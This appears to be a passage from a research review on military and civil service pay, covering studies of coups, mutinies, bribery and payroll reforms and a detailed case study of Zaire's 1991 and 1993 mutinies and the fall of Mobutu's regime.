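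Sabaté and colleagues avoided part of this problem by separating officers' pay from the rest of Spain's military budget for the years 1850 to 1915. Spain had almost one coup attempt a year in the 1830s and early 1840s, and more than 40% of them succeeded. After a coup restored the monarchy in 1874, the country had no successful coup until 1923. Total military spending per officer barely changed until the early twentieth century, so a researcher with only that figure would probably conclude that money had nothing to do with the decline in coups.

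Officers' average pay rose steadily from about 1870, and faster than the pay of civil engineers and senior postal workers. Basic salaries mostly stagnated, and officers gained through promotions and allowances instead. Such allowances could be large. Around 1860, a colonel commanding an infantry regiment of three battalions received 21% on top of his basic salary.

At the same time, Spain's two main parties agreed to take turns in government, so their politicians no longer needed generals to put them in power. Either change could have ended the coups. One military newspaper praised the government in 1893 for keeping generals content with suitable posts, but another complained in 1898 that officers' salaries were miserable. The policy also left Spain with too many officers and an army poorly suited to fighting abroad.

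### Economic slumps

Economic growth is another indirect measure of a government's ability to pay, and it predicts coups more consistently than military spending does. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 factors that earlier researchers had linked to coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. There were several hundred coup attempts in that period, and about half succeeded.

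They wanted results that did not depend on which other factors a researcher chose to include. Each regression contained a few standard factors, such as income, growth and past coups. To these they added the factor they were testing and every possible combination of up to three others. They did this twice, allowing first for differences between world regions and then for differences between individual countries, and ran more than three million regressions in total. They called a factor robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimates lay on the same side of zero.

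Slow growth passed Gassebner and colleagues' strict test, as did a recent history of coups, political crises, strikes and purges. Average income, democracy and every characteristic of the military they tested failed, though they stress that a factor that fails may still matter. Their results also show only correlation, and causation may run both ways because coups damage growth. Measuring growth before the coup reduces this problem, but investors who expected trouble may already have been leaving.

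The contrast between growth and income fits the prediction that a sudden shortfall is more dangerous than lasting poverty. Gassebner and colleagues also cite a 2016 article by Nam Kyu Kim, who argues that short-run economic shocks raise the risk of a coup. But a slump can endanger a ruler without affecting military pay, because plotters may expect less resistance when the public is already angry about the economy.

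Gassebner and colleagues describe an argument by Brett Casper that is closer to the pay explanation. Casper found that countries under International Monetary Fund programmes face a higher coup risk. Casper attributes the coups to loan conditions that limit what a government can give its elite supporters, rather than to the economic crisis that led it to borrow. The losers may include soldiers, but they may also include businesses that had relied on government favours.

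Slumps also raise the risk of a successful coup only modestly in absolute terms. In Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide data, one extra percentage point of growth cuts that risk by 3.9%, from 1.57% a year to about 1.51%. Extending this estimate to a slump that lowers growth by ten points gives a risk of roughly 2.3%. By comparison, a coup in the previous year raises the risk by 164%.

Collier and Hoeffler estimate that raising foreign aid from 5.4% of national income to 9.9%, the African average, increases coup risk by 37%. Because donors may give more to unstable countries, Collier and Hoeffler based the estimate on changes in donors' total aid budgets and on donors' ties to each recipient. They suggest that aid raises the value of controlling the government, much as oil income does in the models of military loyalty.

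### Mutinies as a closer measure of discontent over pay

Mutinies are more useful than coups for studying the effect of wages, because mutineers usually make explicit demands of the government. Ordinary soldiers also lead most mutinies, according to *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025). A government that buys off its officers, as Spain's did, could therefore prevent coups and still face a mutiny by ordinary soldiers.

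In the African data of Schiel and colleagues, coups were more common than mutinies during the cold war, and mutinies have been more common since 1990. One explanation is that other African governments became less willing to accept a coup, so aggrieved soldiers made demands instead. Greater political freedom may also have made it safer to protest. If so, the same unpaid wages might have led to a coup in 1970 and a mutiny in 2000, and a researcher who counted only coups would think the problem had eased.

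Mutinies are less common where growth is faster and where average income is higher. Military governments are no more likely to face them than civilian ones, and a past coup does not help predict them.

Coup attempts seem to be more likely after a mutiny, although the evidence is shaky. Schiel and colleagues estimate the chance of a coup attempt at 2.1% a year one year after a mutiny, 1.9% after two years and 1% after ten. When they account for how recently a country had a coup attempt, the link is no longer statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 12% of the time. Mutinies may make coups more likely, or both may happen in countries whose armies are already in trouble.

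Missing cases add to the uncertainty. Maggie Dwyer had earlier identified 71 mutinies in West and Central Africa between 1960 and 2014. Schiel and colleagues found evidence for 69 of these and another 35 in the same countries and years, which suggests that a careful search of the news can miss a third of mutinies. Powell is preparing a larger dataset that will extend to 2024 and may change the estimates.

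Jaclyn Johnson has compiled worldwide data on 474 mutinies and the same number of coup attempts between 1946 and 2018. Escribà-Folch and colleagues report that earlier cross-country studies, including Johnson's, linked higher military spending per soldier to fewer mutinies. Their own analysis of Johnson's data from 1948 to 2015 supports this less strongly. After accounting for income, growth, population, regime type, conflict and protest, they found that countries that spent more per soldier had slightly fewer mutinies, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

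Unrest had a clearer effect. A civil conflict in the previous year raised the odds of a mutiny by about 90%, and mass protests more than doubled them. Mutinies were less common when the economy grew faster, but this link weakened once Escribà-Folch and colleagues controlled for conflict and protest. Some of the apparent effect of a bad economy may therefore come from the unrest that accompanies it. Soldiers who have to fight rebels or face crowds may also want more pay for the danger, and spending per soldier would not show that their wages had become inadequate.

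Escribà-Folch and colleagues focused on governments that recruit foreigners into their armies, expecting local soldiers to see the recruits as a threat to their jobs, pay and promotion. The odds of a mutiny were 2.8 times as high in years when a government began such recruitment, although the data include only 43 such cases. If this explanation is right, soldiers may rebel over money they expect to lose as well as money the state already owes them.

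Their main example, Uganda under Idi Amin, is weak evidence about the role of pay. Foreigners eventually made up three-quarters of Amin's army, and Ugandan soldiers mutinied several times. But Amin's forces were also killing soldiers from the Acholi and Langi ethnic groups, for whom survival was a far more urgent reason to rebel than promotion prospects.

Foreign recruits may make some mutinies less likely. Escribà-Folch and colleagues found that war was associated with more mutinies only in states without foreign recruits. A possible explanation they suggest is that governments give foreigners the most dangerous or unpopular work, sparing local soldiers. A ruler could reduce discontent this way without raising pay.

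### The price of ending a mutiny

Côte d'Ivoire's payouts in 2017, about $19,000 to each of some 8,500 soldiers, suggest why one payment can lead to demands for another. According to Schiel and colleagues, the first revolt began in January in Bouaké, the second-largest city, where soldiers demanded bonuses, higher pay and better living conditions. It spread to at least eight other cities before the government negotiated a deal.

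In February, members of the special forces mutinied in the town of Adiaké because the deal had left them out. After about two quiet months, a spokesman for the January mutineers announced that they would give up the money the government still owed them. Thousands of soldiers took to the streets in response. In December, soldiers from the January mutiny revolted again over unpaid bonuses and held parts of Bouaké for several days.

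The January deal produced two new grievances. Soldiers it excluded could see what others had won by revolting, and soldiers it covered were now waiting for the rest of a very large sum, which became a new set of government arrears.

The payout also gave other soldiers a strong incentive to try for one. Even a one-in-ten chance of winning the same $19,000 would be worth $1,900 to a soldier, more than the average person produced in a year. The threat of punishment could offset this incentive, but only if the government had enough loyal troops to carry it out. Refusing to pay was also dangerous, since failed talks over bonuses had led to a coup in 1999.

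Schiel and colleagues find that African countries are more likely to have a mutiny if they have had one recently. Soldiers may be learning that mutiny wins concessions, or governments may be leaving the original complaints unresolved. Both seem to have happened in Côte d'Ivoire within a year. The special forces wanted the deal that other soldiers had won, and the soldiers in Bouaké were still waiting for their money.

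## What payroll experiments and interviews show about unpaid soldiers and officials

To learn how individual soldiers and officials react when their pay changes, which national budgets do not show, some researchers have recorded the bribes that police officers take or followed state employees during changes to how governments paid them. Others have asked mutineers and deserters why they acted.

### Whether better-paid police take fewer bribes

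In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop them extorting money from drivers. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang tested whether this worked in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, using records kept by truck drivers on the road from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. At each checkpoint, drivers wrote down who stopped them, how long the stop lasted and what they paid. The records cover 2,147 trips and about 47,000 stops between 2006 and 2012. All the drivers had their papers in order, so officers had no obvious legal reason to charge them.

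Ghanaian customs officers worked the same road but did not get the raise, so they serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, the police spent 19% more time demanding money after July 2010 and took 25–28% more at each stop. The police let 19% of trucks through free, up from 10%, but they also stopped trucks more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before, and the bribes were larger. A comparison with officials on the Burkinabé part of the same trips gave a similar result.

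The estimates for bribe values are less reliable than those for time. Police bribes had been growing relative to customs bribes since 2008, though not in the last year before the raise. Part of the gap after the raise also arose because customs officers began taking less. Even if the police were only continuing an earlier trend, doubling their pay did not reverse it.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise increased officers' pay by less than it increased the income they felt they deserved. A taxi driver in Accra told them that policemen had become "more important" people and now needed an income to match. Relatives or superior officers may also have expected a larger share. The government did not step up enforcement of anti-corruption laws when it raised salaries, and in the efficiency-wage argument, a high salary deters misconduct only if an officer who misbehaves is likely to lose it.

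*Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* reports that other research on public pay and corruption is mixed. One of the few detailed studies to find an effect, cited in *Money matters*, examined a pay cut, which is closer to an unpaid official's situation. Romania cut public sector wages by 25% in 2010. Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut found that school-leaving exam results then improved in public schools relative to private ones, and they attributed this to staff taking more bribes from students. Officials may start taking bribes when they lose income and see no reason to stop when they get it back. If so, police could remain corrupt long after a government resumes paying them.

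### Bribes that pass up the hierarchy

Officers may also extort money because their superiors require it. In *The Real State*, Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022) studied the traffic police of Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. After three years of building trust inside the agency, they worked with 160 people to record what happened on the streets and in the stations. Station managers posted teams of agents at intersections and let them take bribes. In return, each team had to escort a quota of vehicles to the station. The manager then took a bribe himself, according to Sanchez de la Sierra's 2023 presentation of *The Real State*. Agents often used force or invented offences to meet their quotas, according to The African Mirror's *Kinshasa's traffic cops run an extortion scheme*.

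An earlier version of *The Real State* put fines at 22% of the money the Kinshasa branch collected. The rest came from bribes, and the quota scheme brought in 63% of the bribes, or almost half of all revenue. The researchers also reduced the quotas of randomly chosen teams on particular days, and concluded that the quotas made the police worse at managing traffic without improving their enforcement of the traffic code.

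Paying the agents more would not change what their managers demand. In *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme*, Sanchez de la Sierra, Malukisa Nkuku and colleagues therefore advise reformers to target the managers. Income from bribes could keep agents and managers at their posts when the state misses a payroll, as the formal models predict.

### Wages that disappear on the way

In 2009 the Afghan interior ministry and a mobile phone company, Roshan, began sending the salaries of 53 police officers in Wardak province to their phones. The officers received a message and collected the cash from a local agent, so the money no longer passed through their commanders. Take-home pay rose by 30%, according to the US Embassy in Kabul's *Central Bank Agrees to Continue and Expand Mobile Money Pilot Project* (2009), and some officers thought they had received a raise.

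This figure of a 30% increase came from Roshan and the American military, who were running the pilot and wanted to expand it. In MIT Technology Review's *Cashing Out of Corruption* (2012), a Roshan executive gave a different estimate, that about 30% of the officers' pay had been going missing. On a salary of $200 a month, a 30% increase means officers used to receive about $154. If 30% had been going missing, they used to receive $140, and their take-home pay rose by 43%.

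One commander responded by demanding his officers' phones and PINs and trying to collect their salaries himself. The US Embassy in Kabul's *Afghan Central Bank Governor Reiterates Support* (2010) recounts that the agent refused to pay him and the interior minister suspended him. The finance ministry complained that nobody had examined the pilot critically enough, but American officials suspected that the complaint was partly motivated by a quarrel with the interior ministry.

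Mobile pay spread slowly. SIGAR (2014), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, counted 1,100 police on the system five years after it began. "Trusted agents" still paid 18% of the force in cash, and as much as half of that money never reached the police. When a second pilot began in Kapisa province in 2015, police also mistook their full pay for a bonus, according to the Better Than Cash Alliance. The officials who promoted these schemes reported what police received, but not whether the police extorted less or stayed in the force longer.

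### A randomized trial with unpaid teachers

A study of Afghan schools provides better evidence on behaviour. In *Strengthening Fragile States*, Blumenstock, Callen and colleagues (2025) studied about 28,700 education employees, mostly teachers, in three provinces where the Taliban and other armed groups contested or held part of the territory. At the start, the government was on average three and a half months behind with their pay. From 2018 it moved them to salary payments by mobile phone, and the researchers randomly chose which groups of schools would switch first.

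These teachers, unlike the police in Wardak, were losing almost nothing to theft. Those in the comparison group paid less than 1% of a month's salary to get their wages. The switch to mobile salaries also made delays worse at first, because rural areas had too few agents with cash to hand out. In the first year, 44% of the comparison group reported late pay, and the switch raised that share by 39 percentage points.

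New teachers nevertheless became more likely to stay. In the comparison group, 55% of staff hired in the year before the reform left during its first year, and mobile pay reduced this by 27 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Blumenstock and colleagues found no clear effect on longer-serving staff and no increase in attendance. They suggest that the new teachers saw the government making an effort and expected more reliable pay later. This explanation fits the formal models, in which late wages do less harm when people believe the money will come.

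Expectations about the war also seem to have mattered. Employees had to register in person for the new system, and the share who did was about one percentage point higher for every extra point of public confidence that the army would defeat the Taliban. More teachers also quit when the Taliban were advancing. But the confidence figures came from a survey of the general public, so the teachers may have thought differently.

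The randomization has a weakness too. Blumenstock and colleagues left out 341 schools where the phone company had registered almost no one, apparently because it could not work there safely. About half of these schools were in the comparison group, although only a third of the school groups had been assigned to it. The remaining comparison schools may therefore have differed from the rest in more than the date of the switch.

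### Taking Congolese soldiers' pay away from their commanders

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a company commander who declared 150 soldiers used to receive cash for 150, whether or not they existed. A South African assessment in 2004 estimated that 30–50% of the new national army consisted of ghost soldiers, payroll names that matched no serving soldier. Real soldiers were owed $10 a month, and Crisis Group reported that they often did not receive even that.

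The Council of the EU planned in 2005 to separate the payment of Congolese soldiers from the chain of command. European advisers then supervised monthly paydays in the east and supported a biometric census of the army, described in EUSEC RD Congo's *Mission de conseil et d’assistance en matière de réforme* (2012). In late 2012 the government began paying soldiers through banks. According to Bruxelles2's *The reform of the army in the Congo* (2013), 70,000 of 130,000 soldiers had joined the system by June 2013. Officials concluded that a soldier did not exist if nobody withdrew the soldier's pay for three months.

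Paying soldiers through banks reduced theft and made wages more punctual, but Wondo Omanyundu (2020), in *Who's Stealing the FARDC's money?*, describes several ways around it. Commanders could forge a power of attorney and collect a dead soldier's salary. New and remote regiments still received cash. Bonuses, which added up to more than wages, were also paid in cash.

In *Reform of the Payroll System and “Intra-civil Servant’s Corruption”*, Cha’ngom and Tchoupé (2025) estimate from interviews with 2,233 Congolese officials that direct payment into bank accounts reduced the risk of abuse by about a third. Some 36% of the officials had experienced abuses such as deductions or demands for bribes when they collected their pay in cash. Officials who opened accounts early may have differed from the rest, so Cha’ngom and Tchoupé used night-time lighting as a proxy for how easily people in each province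 could reach a bank. This method assumes that richer, better-lit provinces did not have more or less of this abuse for other reasons. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2021, years after many of the events officials were recalling.

The reform weakened discipline. Soldiers with bank accounts felt less obliged to be present, and their immediate commanders lost some authority over them. A commander who hands out wages can steal them, but he can also withhold them from a soldier who has disappeared. Bruxelles2 also reports that some commanders had used the pay of invented soldiers to cover their units' daily expenses.

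IPS's *Local Communities Forced to Pay Salaries of DRC Army and Rebels* (2013) reported that soldiers were still taking illegal taxes from civilians, although army chiefs said average pay had risen from $10 a month in 2006 to $60 in 2013. The researcher Judith Verweijen told Wondo Omanyundu that commanders earn far more from roadblocks, mines and trafficking than from stolen wages, and have to pass some of that income to the senior officers who appointed them. She doubted that higher pay would end this. Verweijen's *Soldiers without an army?* also finds that such patronage helps individual soldiers but weakens their ties to one another and to their commanders.

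Two incidents in 2020 involved money and supplies that the banks did not handle. In January, soldiers in the eastern town of Nyanzale accused their commander of stealing rations, fired into the air and refused to intervene in a kidnapping. In February, attackers killed seven soldiers who were driving more than $100,000 in wages to another regiment. The Kivu Security Tracker, which records violence in the region, reported that soldiers killed four civilians over the next three days. The army denied that the commander had stolen anything, and an officer said the civilians had died in crossfire.

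Paying salaries into bank accounts also doesn't help when the government sends no money. In 2025 Congo's government doubled the pay of soldiers and police after M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured the two largest cities in the east. An officer near the front said that many soldiers had not received even their basic salaries for two months, according to Radar Africa's *Congo doubles soldier salaries as M23 rebels gain ground*.

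### Why mutineers blame their officers

For *Soldiers in Revolt* (2017), Maggie Dwyer interviewed former mutineers in Burkina Faso, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. They often mentioned late or missing pay, but commonly blamed it on corrupt senior officers rather than a shortage of government money. They saw mutiny as a way to bypass those officers and put their case to political leaders.

Soldiers on peacekeeping missions had particular reason to suspect that their pay had been stolen, since they often knew that foreign governments or organizations were helping to fund the mission. Gambian soldiers who returned from Liberia in the early 1990s protested over late allowances. Such soldiers might have waited if they had believed the treasury was empty, but soldiers who believed a general had taken their money had someone to blame and reason to think they could get paid if they made enough trouble.

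Mutineers have an interest in accusing their generals of theft. A soldier who does so can still claim to be loyal to the president, and sounds less selfish than one who simply wants more money. Ordinary soldiers cannot see the treasury's accounts, so they may be wrong about where their pay went, but their suspicions can still cause a mutiny.

### Why soldiers deserted the Syrian army

Money seems to have mattered less in Syria, where tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after the uprising of 2011. Dorothy Ohl, Holger Albrecht and Kevin Koehler interviewed deserters who had escaped to neighbouring countries. In *For Money or Liberty?* (2015), they describe soldiers who objected to the regime's violence against civilians or feared for their own lives. Money had more influence after soldiers deserted, because they still had families to support, and rebel groups with funds found it easier to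 recruit and keep them.

The regime watched its soldiers closely and punished those it caught deserting, so wanting to leave was not enough. *From Disaffection to Desertion* (2016) argues that personal networks helped soldiers act on their discontent. Trusted friends or relatives outside the army could provide information, a hiding place or help crossing the border. A soldier without such contacts might stay even if he hated the regime as much as those who deserted.

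Such networks would matter for unpaid soldiers too. Two soldiers can lose the same wage and make different choices because only one has a cousin near the border. But many of the Syrian deserters left in 2011 and 2012, before the currency had lost most of its value. Their reasons may differ from those of the much poorer soldiers serving when the army collapsed in 2024.

### What researchers have not been able to test

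None of these studies compared people whose wages had stopped with similar people still receiving theirs. Ghana and Romania changed pay levels, and the Afghan trial changed how the government paid teachers who had already gone months without wages. People who put up with losing a quarter of their income may behave very differently when they lose all of it.

Unpaid soldiers and officials may also hold out for a while and then give up suddenly. When Afghan authorities checked the police payroll for ghost officers, they stopped paying many real ones. One officer said he had borrowed so much that shopkeepers would no longer lend to his family, according to WRAL's *30,000 Afghan Police Officers, on Front Line of War, Are Denied Pay*. A researcher who interviewed him while he still had credit might have concluded that he could manage without his salary.

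The Syrian interviews included only soldiers who had escaped, not those who died trying or remained in the army. Suppose 80% of deserters say the killing of civilians made them leave. If 80% of the soldiers who stayed were equally appalled, outrage cannot explain why some left and others did not. Exiles may also prefer to give a foreign researcher a political reason, especially if they hope for asylum.

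The Congolese army almost provided a better test. European advisers wanted to start paying soldiers through banks in one region a month, which would have let researchers compare desertion and extortion between soldiers on the new system and those still waiting for it. But the government found the money to move faster and started in ten regions at once.

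## Zaire: mutinies in 1991 and 1993, collapse in 1997

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, from a coup in 1965 until a rebel army drove him out in May 1997. Soldiers mutinied over their pay in September 1991 and again in January 1993, and Mobutu kept power both times. His regime lasted more than five years after the first mutiny, so missed pay alone cannot explain its fall.

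### Copper, aid and the payroll

The southern province of Shaba once earned 60–80% of Zaire's hard currency through Gécamines, the state copper and cobalt company. *Zaire*, by Willame, Leclercq and colleagues, traces the decline to the mid-1970s, when the copper price collapsed, a badly planned nationalization disrupted trade, and war closed the railway that carried the ore through Angola. Output per head, in 1993 dollars, fell from $330 in 1975 to less than $140 in 1993. Foreign aid filled part of the gap and peaked at more than $800 million in 1990.

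One night in May 1990, masked men attacked students at the University of Lubumbashi and killed an unknown number of them. McNulty (1999), in *The Collapse of Zaïre*, blames Mobutu's guard, the Special Presidential Division (DSP in French). Kabuya Kalala and Tshiunza Mbiye write in *Patrimonialisme et implosion de l'Etat en RDC* that foreign governments and international lenders reacted by stopping their aid one after another. If McNulty is right, violence by the best-treated soldiers cost the government money it needed to pay the rest.

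Kamoto, one of Gécamines's richest mines, also caved in. Willame and colleagues say this set off a financial crash in which 500,000 to 600,000 public servants went unpaid. But they date the cave-in to September 1991, the month of the first mutiny. If that date is right, the cave-in came too late to explain why soldiers were already short of money.

Willame and colleagues estimate that people close to the presidency and a wider circle of "barons" stole about $1 billion from the treasury between 1984 and 1989. Congolese soldiers were supposed to get $10 a month in the early 2000s. At that wage, an army of 100,000 would cost $12 million a year, so $1 billion would have paid it for more than 80 years. Mobutu's government probably could have paid its soldiers in the 1980s if it had made them a priority. But Willame and colleagues thought that by the mid-1990s the country could support only a fraction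 of its armed forces and civil service.

Mobutu spread the shortage unevenly. *Looting, Congo style* (Guy 2021), a reporter's recollection thirty years later, describes a ruler who had lost the Western backing he needed to pay everyone, kept his guard fed and let ordinary soldiers loot. According to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1991*, magistrates went on strike from May to December 1991 over wages that inflation had severely eroded, and the universities could not pay their staff. The report lists the guard, the DSP, among the security forces and states that members of virtually all of these forces joined in that year's looting, so the guard's privileges may not have kept all of its men content.

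### The mutiny of September 1991

Paratroopers of the 31st Parachute Brigade began the mutiny in Kinshasa, the capital, on 23 September. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zaire Looting Is Linked to Frustration Over Economy, Reforms* reported that soldiers were protesting over a missed pay rise, while Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that they had not been paid at all. Inflation made the difference smaller than it sounds. The State Department put inflation at almost 4,000% by the end of the year. At a steady pace, that is about 36% a month, so a soldier whose wage stood still for three months would have lost roughly 60% of his purchasing power.

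Civilians soon joined the soldiers in looting shops, factories and foreigners' houses. Looters also attacked the home of Isaac Kalonji Mutumbayi, who presided over the national conference, one of several that African oppositions had won from their rulers at the time. Smaller revolts had already broken out in Kinshasa in December 1990 and June 1991, and in the diamond town of Mbujimayi in May. According to Willame and colleagues, looting had reached almost every city by the end of October, and the mood was often festive. The news agency AFP reported that in Uvira, on the eastern border, soldiers of the 413th battalion started looting on 28 October and residents followed.

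France first sent about 250 soldiers from its bases in the Central African Republic and Chad, and eventually several thousand. Belgium sent paratroopers, and the United States lent France transport planes, according to Stars and Stripes' *Foreigners flee Zaire in boats, planes* (1991). The campaign group Human Rights Watch says they came to evacuate some 20,000 foreigners. The French defence minister, Pierre Joxe, said the troops had gone only to protect French citizens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zaire Army Riots Test Regime* noted that this was a change from 1978, when French soldiers helped crush a rebellion against Mobutu.

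Estimates of the death toll rose over time. State radio reported 12 deaths. Stars and Stripes reported more than 30 on 26 September and about 100 the next day, with between 1,250 and 1,750 injured. Later, Human Rights Watch reported at least 200 deaths and The Independent reported 250. These later figures are more plausible because the early counts covered only the first days in Kinshasa, but neither source explains how it reached its figure.

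Mobutu called the violence an insurrection. By the end of the week he had agreed to share power with the opposition in a coalition government, for the first time according to Time's *Army on The Loose*. He accepted the opposition leader Etienne Tshisekedi as prime minister, but Tshisekedi refused to acknowledge his constitution, and Mobutu soon dismissed him. Two more prime ministers followed before the end of the year.

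On 7 October the government also published a new pay scale for soldiers and officials that multiplied state salaries by more than ten, to 1.5 million zaires for an usher and 15 million for the most senior officials. It printed money to cover a budget gap that had grown about sevenfold. Kabuya Kalala and Tshiunza Mbiye, who describe the recipients as millionaires on paper, date the start of hyperinflation from this decision. Inflation of 4,000% multiplies prices by about forty, so if a soldier got only this tenfold raise in 1991, his pay bought about a quarter as much at the end of the year as at the beginning.

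### The five-million-zaire note

Soldiers continued to rebel over pay. In December 1992, troops in Kisangani, a river port 750 miles from the capital, arrested the regional governor and systematically looted the town, according to The Independent's *Zairean troops 'revolt over pay'* (1992). State radio said the soldiers were unhappy with their wages.

By then Mobutu and Tshisekedi both claimed to govern. The national conference had put Tshisekedi back in office as prime minister, while Mobutu remained president and controlled the army. To keep up with inflation, Mobutu ordered a five-million-zaire note, purportedly worth $2 according to Time's *Tender into Tinder*. Tshisekedi considered the note inflationary, declared it illegal and called on shopkeepers to refuse it, which most did. On 28 January 1993 soldiers in Kinshasa rioted when they discovered that they could not spend their pay.

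The state had paid the soldiers, but their wages were worthless because Mobutu's rival had enough influence over merchants to get the new notes refused. This was therefore not a case of salary arrears or, strictly, of inflation. The soldiers learned that their pay was worthless at about the same time, which the formal models treat as especially dangerous. Men from the Kokolo camp looted homes, shops and warehouses. The refusal may have helped Mobutu by giving soldiers someone else to blame. *Zaire's 'Caligula' clings to power* (Dixon 1993), an article hostile to Mobutu, reports that soldiers and officials had not received proper pay for months, so the new notes may have been only the latest grievance.

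Much of the population had looted alongside the soldiers in 1991, but in 1993, according to Human Rights Watch, the soldiers terrorized the population. Mobutu's response was also much harsher than in 1991. The DSP, the Civil Guard and a military intelligence service raced through the city in armoured vehicles and used heavy weapons and grenades against the mutineers. Amnesty International (1993) accused DSP soldiers of carrying out executions with impunity in the weeks that followed, including those of two people who were burying a man at a Kinshasa cemetery.

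Counts of the dead from January 1993 differ by a factor of more than twenty:

| Source | Deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent, citing Médecins Sans Frontières | At least 45 | Dead reported by the medical charity after visits to five Kinshasa hospitals |
| Time | Up to 50 | Civilians only |
| The Independent, a later report | At least 80 | All deaths in the riots |
| Amnesty International | Over 300 | All deaths in the riots, including civilians and foreigners |
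| Human Rights Watch | Hundreds | Civilians |
| Dixon | Up to 1,000 | Deaths over several days as elite troops crushed the mutiny |

Staff visiting hospitals would have missed bodies that families buried at home and soldiers who died in their barracks. Two human rights organizations independently put the toll in the hundreds, which seems the safest estimate. The highest figure could be right if the DSP killed large numbers of mutineers, but Dixon's article gives no source for it.

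One of the dead was the French ambassador, Philippe Bernard, apparently killed by machine-gun fire at his embassy. McNulty notes that France neither broke with Mobutu nor opened an inquiry.

### What the looting cost the treasury

The State Department estimated that the riots of 23–24 September 1991 alone destroyed at least 100,000 waged jobs in the Kinshasa area. A looted factory stops paying customs duties, company tax and taxable wages, so soldiers who looted businesses in place of pay also reduced what the state could pay them later. Kabuya Kalala and Tshiunza Mbiye call the destruction of 1991 and 1993 a decisive turning point for the economy. The economy shrank by almost half between 1990 and 1997, but it is hard to say how much of that decline came from looting, because mining was failing and donors were leaving in the same years.

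The government created money to replace the lost revenue. Faustin Birindwa, whom Mobutu installed as prime minister in 1993, had reportedly said that he would worry very little about collecting taxes and customs duties as long as he could create money. Inflation reduced the value of the taxes his government did collect. The economist Philippe Beaugrand later modelled this effect for Zaire.

In October 1993 Birindwa's government issued a new currency at three to the dollar. A year later, according to McNulty, a dollar bought 4,000, so an unchanged wage had lost more than 99.9% of its dollar value. The two Kasai provinces, centre of the diamond trade, refused the new money. Businessmen who had financed the printing of the notes had extra ones made with duplicate serial numbers and slipped them into circulation. The government confiscated shipments of these counterfeits and used them to pay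 civil servants.

Willame and colleagues report that local businessmen in Kivu in the east and Bas-Zaire in the west paid the salaries of some garrisons to avoid being looted. The payments calmed the towns that could afford them, but also gave the garrisons more reason to please the businessmen than to obey orders from Kinshasa.

### Whether Mobutu wanted the looting

Several writers have suggested that Mobutu let soldiers loot instead of paying them, or even planned the riots. Kabuya Kalala and Tshiunza Mbiye make the strongest claim, that his services organized the looting of 1991, at first to punish former allies who had abandoned him. Their source is a private remark by Mulumba Lukoji, then prime minister. Lukoji was well placed to know, but he led the government that had failed to pay the soldiers, and a plot by the president's men would have shifted the blame away from him. The attack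 on the home of the national conference's president is consistent with such a plot, but also with a crowd targeting rich politicians.

Mobutu's behaviour during and after the mutiny makes it less likely that he staged it. Within a week he gave up part of his power, at least on paper. The military command repeatedly warned soldiers against looting, and the authorities arrested more than 1,000 soldiers and deserters. According to the encyclopedia article *1991 Zaire unrest*, Mobutu also ended parachute training, officially for lack of equipment but mostly because he feared that the 31st Brigade would attack his palace from the air. This looks more like the reaction of a ruler surprised by the mutiny, although one who had staged it might also have come to fear the mutineers.

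There is better evidence that he tolerated looting once it had happened. The same article says he did not prosecute or discipline any of the soldiers involved, which is consistent with the arrests if the authorities let the men go. The UN Mapping Report's *Failure of the democratisation process and regional crisis* infers from the security forces' impunity between 1993 and 1996 that the highest authorities covered for their crimes and perhaps encouraged them. The crimes included pillage, but the report is mainly about the repression of opponents.

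McNulty argues that soldiers decided to live off the land, and that this remained their usual practice for the rest of the regime. Mobutu did not have to order this, only to leave them unpaid and unpunished and to send in the DSP when they endangered the capital, as he did in 1993.

### How the army fell apart

Zaire's army lived by predation and, as the formal models predict for such an army, fell apart quickly once it was attacked. Its predation was already evident in October 1990, when Mobutu sent troops to help President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda fight rebels. They robbed and raped so many Rwandan civilians that Habyarimana had to ask Mobutu to withdraw them.

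The war that ended the regime began in October 1996 in Kivu, where the authorities had been persecuting Rwandan-speaking minorities. The rebels joined other groups in the AFDL, an alliance led by Laurent Kabila, a veteran opponent of Mobutu. According to McNulty, they would surround a town but leave one road open, announce that the town had fallen, and wait for the government's soldiers to loot it and flee. Kisangani fell this way in March 1997, and Kinshasa fell on 17 May.

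Decades of extortion had left the army with no popular support. Civilians either helped the rebels or did not resist them. When Kabila's men entered the capital, residents danced around the burnt remains of seven government soldiers, according to an Associated Press report in the Minnesota Daily. The rebels set up sites where defeated troops could hand in their weapons, then executed some of those troops. Soldiers who had preyed on civilians had good reason to flee before the front reached them.

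McNulty says that Mobutu's organized defense came almost entirely from mercenaries, from the defeated Rwandan army and militias that had carried out the 1994 genocide, and later from UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. The mercenaries fought for pay, but the other groups had different reasons. The Rwandans faced revenge or trial if they lost, and UNITA stood to lose its bases and supply routes in Zaire.

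### Pay, invasion and the loss of foreign protectors

The mutineers of 1991 and 1993 wanted money and goods, and they got both by looting. No organized force was ready to seize the palace while they looted, and in 1993 the DSP was willing to shoot them. Mobutu also divided the opposition by offering its leaders posts. In November 1991 Herman Cohen, the American official responsible for Africa, told senators that civil war would follow unless Mobutu kept his office and his authority over the army. Belgium, France and the United States chose not to remove Mobutu, though Herbert Weiss, whom McNulty cites, thought they could have done so fairly easily at this point.

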